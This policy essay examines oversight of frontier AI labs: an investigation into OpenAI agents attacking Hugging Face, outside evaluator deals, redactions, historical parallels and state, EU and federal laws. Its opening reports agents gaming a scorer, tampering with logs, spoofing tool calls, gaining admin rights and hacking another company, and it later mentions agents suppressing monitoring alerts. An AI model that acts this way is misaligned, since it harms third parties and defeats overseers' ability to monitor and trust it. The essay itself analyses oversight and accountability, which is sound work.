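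Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a general way to fool it. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, while others tried to alter the logs or interfere with the scoring itself. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

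Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which had hired Greenblatt for the investigation. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August.

The team agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The team did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. It also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The last omission looks important now because California, in its November lawsuit, describes the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed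 a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation that the investigation was not designed to test.

### What the investigators saw

For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. A set chosen this way will contain many attackers and few agents that used the message board for something else. On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. These came from a search for every agent that had touched the main message board, so the team could compare agents that joined the attack with agents that did not.

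The investigators then checked how complete the new set was. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check was not fully independent. But to hide an agent, someone would have had to remove its traces from both without leaving inconsistencies, which is much harder than leaving out a file.

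The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. It could not search OpenAI's infrastructure itself and had to ask for additional data. It also could not run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it kept the team from testing how the model would behave in a slightly different situation.

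Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Three people could not have read one of these in six days, let alone 1,300 transcripts. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large groups of other agents and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators tried to check this work by hand but found it hard to follow. They admit that they took some time to notice some of the agents' errors and probably missed others. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

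GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of misconduct when it acts, it may overlook the same kind when it reads a transcript. The investigators could have used another company's model as a check, but OpenAI would then have had to send its most sensitive records to a competitor's system or find a way to run that model on its own premises.

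Agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, the team found "spoofed" tool calls, where the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. All of these seemed to be small experiments. The team found no agent that had succeeded in erasing its tracks, but could not rule this out. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents a day later.

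The main findings are still well supported. The number of agents, the existence of the board and the attack don't depend on subtle judgements by an AI agent, and the report quotes many of the agents' own words. Claims about how common a certain kind of reasoning was deserve more caution, because the investigators relied more heavily on AI agents to find and classify it.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They had to remove part of one agent's pseudonym because OpenAI considered it intellectual property. They changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from the company.

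In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that they were aware that embarrassing OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after the next incident. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redacting the report, but that they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this. A company can influence a report without a right to veto it if the investigators hope to be invited back.

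### From the September pledges to the October talks

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators much more access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who would work inside it with access to internal systems. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and days later the company said that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord, which also calls for independent evaluation.

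The companies offered less generous terms in private negotiations, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, one of them said, Anthropic's position had begun to shift in some of the talks. A contract that Reuters saw already barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

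Both companies disputed parts of this. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

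The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. Reuters' sources described two possible precautions: company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. The second seems reasonable, since an evaluator who had learned one company's training methods would still know them while working at a rival. The first would do more damage, because employees would have to mention problems in front of a colleague, and the company would learn what the evaluators suspected before they had finished looking.

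Evaluators asked for broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. METR added more specific proposals on 14 October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits of evaluators' access.

### What the companies agreed to

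Anthropic announced its terms the next day. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

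OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The table compares the seven arrangements, with a dash where there is no information.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Staff and internal messages | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | – | Tools and systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams; staff encouraged to share information | None | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
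| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | One review | More limited than METR's | – | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial tests, whether models behave as intended | – | More limited than METR's | – | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Pre-approved staff; no Slack | – | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information |
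| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring | – | No Slack | None | After redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks | Pre-approved researchers; no Slack | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
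| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | – | No Slack | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September pledges. Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that the evaluators can publish their assessments without prior approval.

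Anthropic's outside evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in most cases, the architecture of its models. The first two have little to do with whether a model is dangerous, but architecture may affect whether anyone can read a model's reasoning, which is what the safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI were worried about. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak architectural details. It says it will generally try to share them after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR may therefore still get them, but it has to persuade Anthropic first.

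Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared them to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admitted the comparison was imperfect. Krell replies that big banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic, calling the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, since six people with wide access can still find a great deal, as long as nobody takes their silence about the rest of the company as evidence that nothing is wrong there.

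### Why critics think OpenAI fell short

OpenAI's assessors have narrower assignments. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These are good questions, and the team will have far more time to study them than a six-day assessment would allow.

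OpenAI sets much stricter conditions on talking to staff than Anthropic does. It approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who isn't on the approved list therefore can't tell Apollo about a problem in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

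Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an approved engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule is fair to OpenAI because it keeps gossip out of the report, but evaluators often need conversation most when facts leave no record.

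Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest answer to whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, at least for Transluce's own team. It says Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and decides whether to grant requests for additional information. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it, a serious restriction because outsiders have no other way to study such a model. Transluce will, however, publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI foundation's board.

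METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, engineers reward a model for successful behaviour, so the run is a likely place to find out whether they have accidentally rewarded cheating. METR can set its own priorities within the run, but Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine is very critical of the whole programme and discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, though its account of the terms largely agrees with what the assessors have published.

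Goodfire hardly belongs on the same list, because its work may well make OpenAI's models safer but is not an independent check on the company. It will analyse what happens inside models during training, chiefly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

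Mowshowitz concluded on 28 November that OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing capable assessors, but has not done what Altman promised. He pointed out that OpenAI mentioned its commitments under the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. Von Arx objected that no outsider has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

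OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims. That may be true of the claims OpenAI has chosen to have tested, but employee-like access would also let an evaluator find out if it had chosen the wrong ones. On the published terms, OpenAI's programme is useful but clearly weaker than what Altman promised. The follow-up that Transluce expects in early 2027 will show whether the company intends to close the gap.

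### What a redaction takes out

Even an evaluator with excellent access has to produce something the public can read. METR puts a short statement at the front of a report to tell readers whether they are missing anything important. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no company removed information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The report on Hugging Face has a similar statement about OpenAI.

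METR therefore judges a redaction by whether the missing information was important to its conclusions and, if so, whether readers can learn from the public text that something is missing and roughly what it was. A company can remove the name of an outside service without raising either concern. If it removes the only evidence for a claim, METR tries to agree with the company on how to describe what is missing. If they can't agree, METR says in its opening statement that something important is missing. This puts some pressure on the company to agree, because a warning at the front of a report may embarrass it more than a bland description inside.

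The weakness of this approach is that METR judges a passage's importance by its effect on METR's own conclusions. A passage that made no difference to METR might have led another expert to a different conclusion. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's reasoning gives them some reason to do so, but they can't check its judgement on a passage they have never seen.

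In November 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report that deals with automated research. Anthropic gave the reviewers test scores of unreleased models and internal estimates of progress, and let them interview its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. They also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but that development could accelerate further by default.

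Anthropic redacted the review heavily. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, argued in a public statement that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He called it a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

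His second reason is strong. If a method has doubled the speed of research at one company, a description of it might do the same at five others. But both reasons lead to the same redactions, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have published the passages if only its profits had been at stake. The commercial reason was unusually pressing because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

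The redactions also make the main finding harder to interpret. In August Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's figure doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a company can also develop models faster by hiring people or buying more chips. If most of the speedup came from chips, progress might slow when money or electricity runs short, whereas if AI was the main cause, better models could speed up the work on their successors. These possibilities call for very different responses, and Anthropic removed the passages that would help readers tell which is true.

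Instead of publishing everything, a company could give the full text to a second group of experts who had no part in the first review and let them say publicly whether they agree with it. Transluce's agreement to send its unredacted findings to a board committee is a step in this direction, though the committee's members oversee OpenAI and are not outsiders. Adding a second group would create some risk of a leak, but far less risk than publication, and it would reduce the drawback that McCandlish concedes.

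### Money and independence

METR accepts no payment from the companies for its evaluations. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably offend any one of them without endangering its funding. It accepts free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee because METR can't use it to pay salaries, but large investigations would be considerably more expensive without it.

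Its dependence on access is harder to remove. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them and can choose someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR had taken no fee from OpenAI, but the footnote in the Hugging Face report shows that it still worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators. Evaluators have nevertheless reported unwelcome results. For instance, METR and Redwood staff publicly reported weaknesses they found when they tested how the companies monitor their own agents.

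Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic named Accenture's subsidiary Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture is a consultancy that earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer, and a damning report could cost it more than the evaluation is worth. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires that its evaluators own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Faculty meets this requirement depends on how much other business Accenture does that involves Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic could publish that figure. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which is a good argument for publishing it.

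The companies' worries about leaks are at least partly justified. On 31 August, METR reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Neither incident seems very serious, but an evaluator that knows the secrets of several AI companies is an obvious target, and it has far less money to spend on security than those companies do.

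It therefore makes sense for evaluators to work on the company's premises and computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic and Transluce's will at OpenAI. The records then never need to leave the building. But a company can usually see what people do on computers it owns, including which files they open and who writes to them. An employee who sends an evaluator a warning over the company's network can't be sure that her manager won't read it, so evaluators and staff also need a channel the company doesn't control.

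## What governments can demand to know

METR has desks at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic could withdraw the invitation. A government doesn't need an invitation. It can require companies by law to report, and it can send in inspectors and punish anyone who lies to them. But governments also have secret projects, which legislators have often found just as hard to check.

### Senator Truman and the plant at Pasco

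In 1941 the US Senate created a committee, chaired by Senator Harry Truman of Missouri, to look for waste in military spending. In 1943 its staff asked the War Department about an enormous building site near Pasco, Washington. The site was Hanford, where the Manhattan Project was going to make plutonium.

On 17 June 1943 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, discussed the Hanford plant with Truman by telephone. Stimson said it was part of a very important secret development, and that he was one of only two or three men who knew about it. Truman replied that Stimson need not say another word, and dropped the inquiry. In March 1944, after more complaints about waste at the plant, Truman tried again. Stimson refused, and wrote in his diary that Truman was a nuisance.

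Stimson had a genuine reason, since the country was at war and Senate committees leak. He still kept out a checker whom the Senate had appointed for this kind of work. In July 1943 Truman wrote to a former colleague that the plant was for a weapon that would make a terrible explosion. He knew that the project existed and roughly what it was for, so the secret was not deep in Pozen's sense, but he couldn't examine the project's accounts.

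A few members of Congress learned more once the Manhattan Project needed their votes. In February 1944 Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders about the bomb, and Senate leaders were told some months later. The leaders of both chambers agreed to get the money approved without telling other members what it was for. They could have refused, but they had to rely on project officials to tell them how the money was being spent. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

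The cost of this secrecy is hard to estimate. The project spent about $2 billion and produced a working bomb. If it also wasted a few hundred million, no independent auditor could have noticed in time for anyone to stop it.

### Programmes that eight members hear about

Congress now has a legal right to know about special access programmes, which are US government programmes with tighter limits on access than their classification level alone requires. Under a 1987 law, the secretary of defence must report every year on the Pentagon's programmes to the armed services committees of the House and Senate, and to the subcommittees in each chamber that approve defence spending. The Pentagon must also notify them of any new programme at least 30 days before starting it.

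The secretary can leave information out of the report if he decides that including it would harm national security. He must then give it to the chair and the senior opposition member of each of the four groups, eight people in all. Officials call programmes handled this way "waived programmes".

This is a great improvement on 1943, because the eight members are told about a programme instead of having to stumble on it, and they can try to cut its budget. But they are busy politicians who mostly work without their usual staff. If one of them suspects that an engineer's estimate is wrong, she may not be able to show it to anyone who could check it. She would also find it hard to persuade the rest of her committee to cancel a programme she can't describe to them.

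### The A-12

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft that the US Navy developed as a special access programme. In January 1988 the navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a development contract capped at about $4.8 billion. The aircraft was too heavy, and the work fell behind schedule.

In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, reviewed the military's main aircraft programmes and told Congress that the A-12 was in good shape. About five weeks later the contractors told the navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the price limit by more than they could afford. Cheney cancelled the programme in January 1991, after the government had paid about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft.

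Congress had a legal right to the truth, but Cheney gave it a wrong answer that he seems to have believed. Chester Paul Beach, a navy lawyer who investigated, found that people in and around the programme had good evidence of the trouble before Cheney testified. Pentagon cost analysts had projected a large overrun, but the managers preferred more optimistic estimates, and the warning didn't reach him.

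Special access was only part of the cause. Managers of ordinary military programmes also hide bad news, and Beach thought the problem was cultural and would recur elsewhere. But many more people follow an ordinary aircraft programme, including committee staff, auditors, competitors and trade journalists, and any of them can ask why the aircraft has gained so much weight. The A-12's restrictions kept most of these people away, so a few optimists had more influence over what their superiors believed.

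Secrecy also made it harder to determine who was at fault. The contractors sued, claiming among other things that the government had withheld what it already knew about stealth technology. The courts found that they couldn't try this claim without exposing military secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled for neither side on it. The parties didn't settle until 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

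### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

US law gives inspectors much stronger rights over laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria or the Ebola virus. The rules, which rest on a law of 2002, apply to universities and companies as well as government laboratories:

- A laboratory must register before it may possess anything on the official list, and must renew its registration at least every three years.
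- The FBI checks each person who will have access.
- The laboratory records what it holds, who had access to it and when.
- Inspectors may enter without notice and copy the records.
- Staff must report a theft, loss or release immediately.

None of this requires the laboratory to publish its research. It may keep its methods from competitors and its floor plan from terrorists, but it may not withhold either from the inspector. AI companies keep similar access records for their own purposes, but no inspector has a standing right to enter and read them.

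Other industries have comparable rules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies, which submit detailed plans before they run a trial. In both cases the government starts checking before there is a product to sell. Stix and colleagues found that limits on internal access and use recur across such industries.

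Inspection has also failed. In July 2014 scientists found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on a government research campus in Maryland. Only two laboratories in the world are supposed to have the virus. The vials were unregistered because nobody knew they were there. In 2015 it emerged that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories for years, believing that radiation had killed it. The laboratory was registered, but registration does little to prevent such mistakes when everyone trusts the same faulty method.

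A list also suits pathogens better than AI models. Anthrax is on the list because scientists know what it does, and a stored sample doesn't become something else. Nobody knows exactly what a new model can do before testing it, and engineers may retrain it the following week. A register of models would therefore need updating much more often than a register of stored pathogens. The right to enter a building and read its records would be equally useful for both.

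### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53, the frontier AI act in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report even on models they use only internally. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human supervision. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

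Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the documents they publish, they may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could read it later even if no outsider sees it now.

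New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. Kwon and Casper note that the act, as it stood in January 2026, applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

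DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Illinois's law is the only one of the three state laws to require outside audits. That duty begins in 2028, so for now a company can comply with all three without an outsider checking its reports.

The European Union's AI Act applies when a company places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so the act probably covers a company that connects a general-purpose model to its internal tools and lets staff in Europe work with it. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, tells them to assess serious risks over a model's whole life, including before release. But they have to give regulators the detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model kept off the market, regulators mainly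 receive the company's general safety framework.

| Law | What the regulator learns about internal models | Incident deadline | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No outside check required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a register of developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No outside check required |
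| Illinois, SB 315 | – | – | Outside auditors, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | General safety framework; detailed model report only at market release | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office can request documents and test models |

The incident reports in the table go to governments, not to victims. If a company's agent breaks into someone's server, the company may have to tell an office in Sacramento or Brussels within days, but these rules don't require it to tell the server's owner. They would not have shortened the 29 days that Services Australia waited to be told after OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in.

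### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changes, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. All three remain, though some of the laws narrow them.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both tell companies to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", though their scope depends partly on it. Anthropic said its staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data. Most people would call that extensive, but a lawyer could argue that the word refers to the number of users or the share of the company's work that depends on the model.

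The EU exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption covers, for example, a model built to study how models go wrong, but not one that speeds up the development of commercial products. Theirs is the more natural reading, because a company that sells models does its research partly to sell better ones. But the exemption's boundaries are untested. It is also doubtful that EU rules apply if only staff in San Francisco use the model.

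The attack on Hugging Face may not have been a reportable incident in California. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Deceiving the developer counts without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to fool the scoring program, in a test designed to measure hacking. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued that the attack didn't meet the law's definition, though it would be strange if hundreds of agents could break into another company without meeting it.

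Quarterly summaries can also miss a lot. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report, because both state laws let it write its own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure. In a real case, OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities to concluding that it had them. A regulator who received a summary at the end of July might not have received another until the end of October.

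The EU code handles this better. Companies must update a model report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change, such as giving the model more tools, has materially undermined their case for its safety. The company still judges what is material. It would help to compare the model with its state at the last full assessment, rather than the previous week, so that small changes are counted together.

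Regulators' dependence on the companies is the most serious of the three gaps, because no outsider can watch an internal model in use. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator may have to show that the law covers a model before she can demand information about it, but needs that information to show that the law applies. New York's register partly solves this, since the state can use it to see which companies to ask, though not which models they have.

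The American states also receive summaries, not test results. Anthropic's public report of February 2026 missed the platforms where its biological filters were off, and a summary of the same assessment would have missed them too. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test a model, but it has to know what to ask for. The rules for pathogens suggest a remedy that no law in the table requires. Each company would keep a current list of its internal models, with their uses and safeguards, and an inspector could arrive unannounced and compare the list with what is on the company's computers.

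### Promises and inquiries

The federal government has mostly relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord, but no agency can punish a company for ignoring it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary "statement of principles" on "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

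An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework, also voluntary, under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The government learns a good deal if companies cooperate, but it can't compel disclosure from a company that has something to hide.

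Promises can still have legal consequences, because a company that publicly claims to follow strict safety practices but doesn't may be deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to hand over documents. A senior official confirmed at the end of September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI*. The inquiry concerns dangers to consumers, so it is poorly suited to examining an internal model that no consumer has used.

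A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, although the main model in the attack was an internal one. Florida went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

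### California's suit against OpenAI

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

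Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had obstructed the investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relies on the news site CyberScoop, the state claims that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some of its own blog posts, and several dozen partly blacked-out messages to outsiders that described incidents only in general terms. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", because OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions.

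OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI responded politely but slowly. A judge could settle the matter by comparing the questions in the subpoena with the documents OpenAI sent.

The suit makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public of constant oversight. The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or many people. No court has ruled on either claim.

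Both laws Bonta chose are old and general. They let the state argue that OpenAI's testing as a whole was dangerous, without having to prove that one event met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. They also protect people who aren't OpenAI's customers, including the owners of hacked servers.

The fines would be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the roughly 80 reported incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI's foundation and its company would together owe about $400,000. The state could ask the court to count violations differently, and it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. For oversight, the most valuable part of the lawsuit is the court process, in which each side can demand documents and question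 witnesses under oath. A judge can let the state's lawyers read trade secrets while keeping them from the public.

Much of the state's evidence seems to come from OpenAI. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported the 80 incidents, and the Associated Press adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A rival's lawyers may conclude it is safer to publish less. This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, because a company that must report incidents anyway gains much less from keeping quiet.

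California, too, has a financial interest in the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued one of the two companies anyway, but a state that depends on an industry's taxes may hesitate to close a laboratory.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would give the federal government much of what the states lack. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the main duties, which grow with the size of the company:

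- Large developers would register, report catastrophic risks from internal use, and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time.
- A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce.
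- The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, at first for up to 45 days.

The power to stop internal use is the most important of these, because withdrawing a product doesn't affect a model that was never for sale. The bill would also count any loss of control over a model as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, which closes a gap in California's definition. OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

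One weakness of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, and "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. Engineers could therefore transform a model that never leaves the company without making what the bill counts as a substantial modification. Kwon and Casper's worry about outdated assessments would remain, although the verifier's constant access would partly address it.

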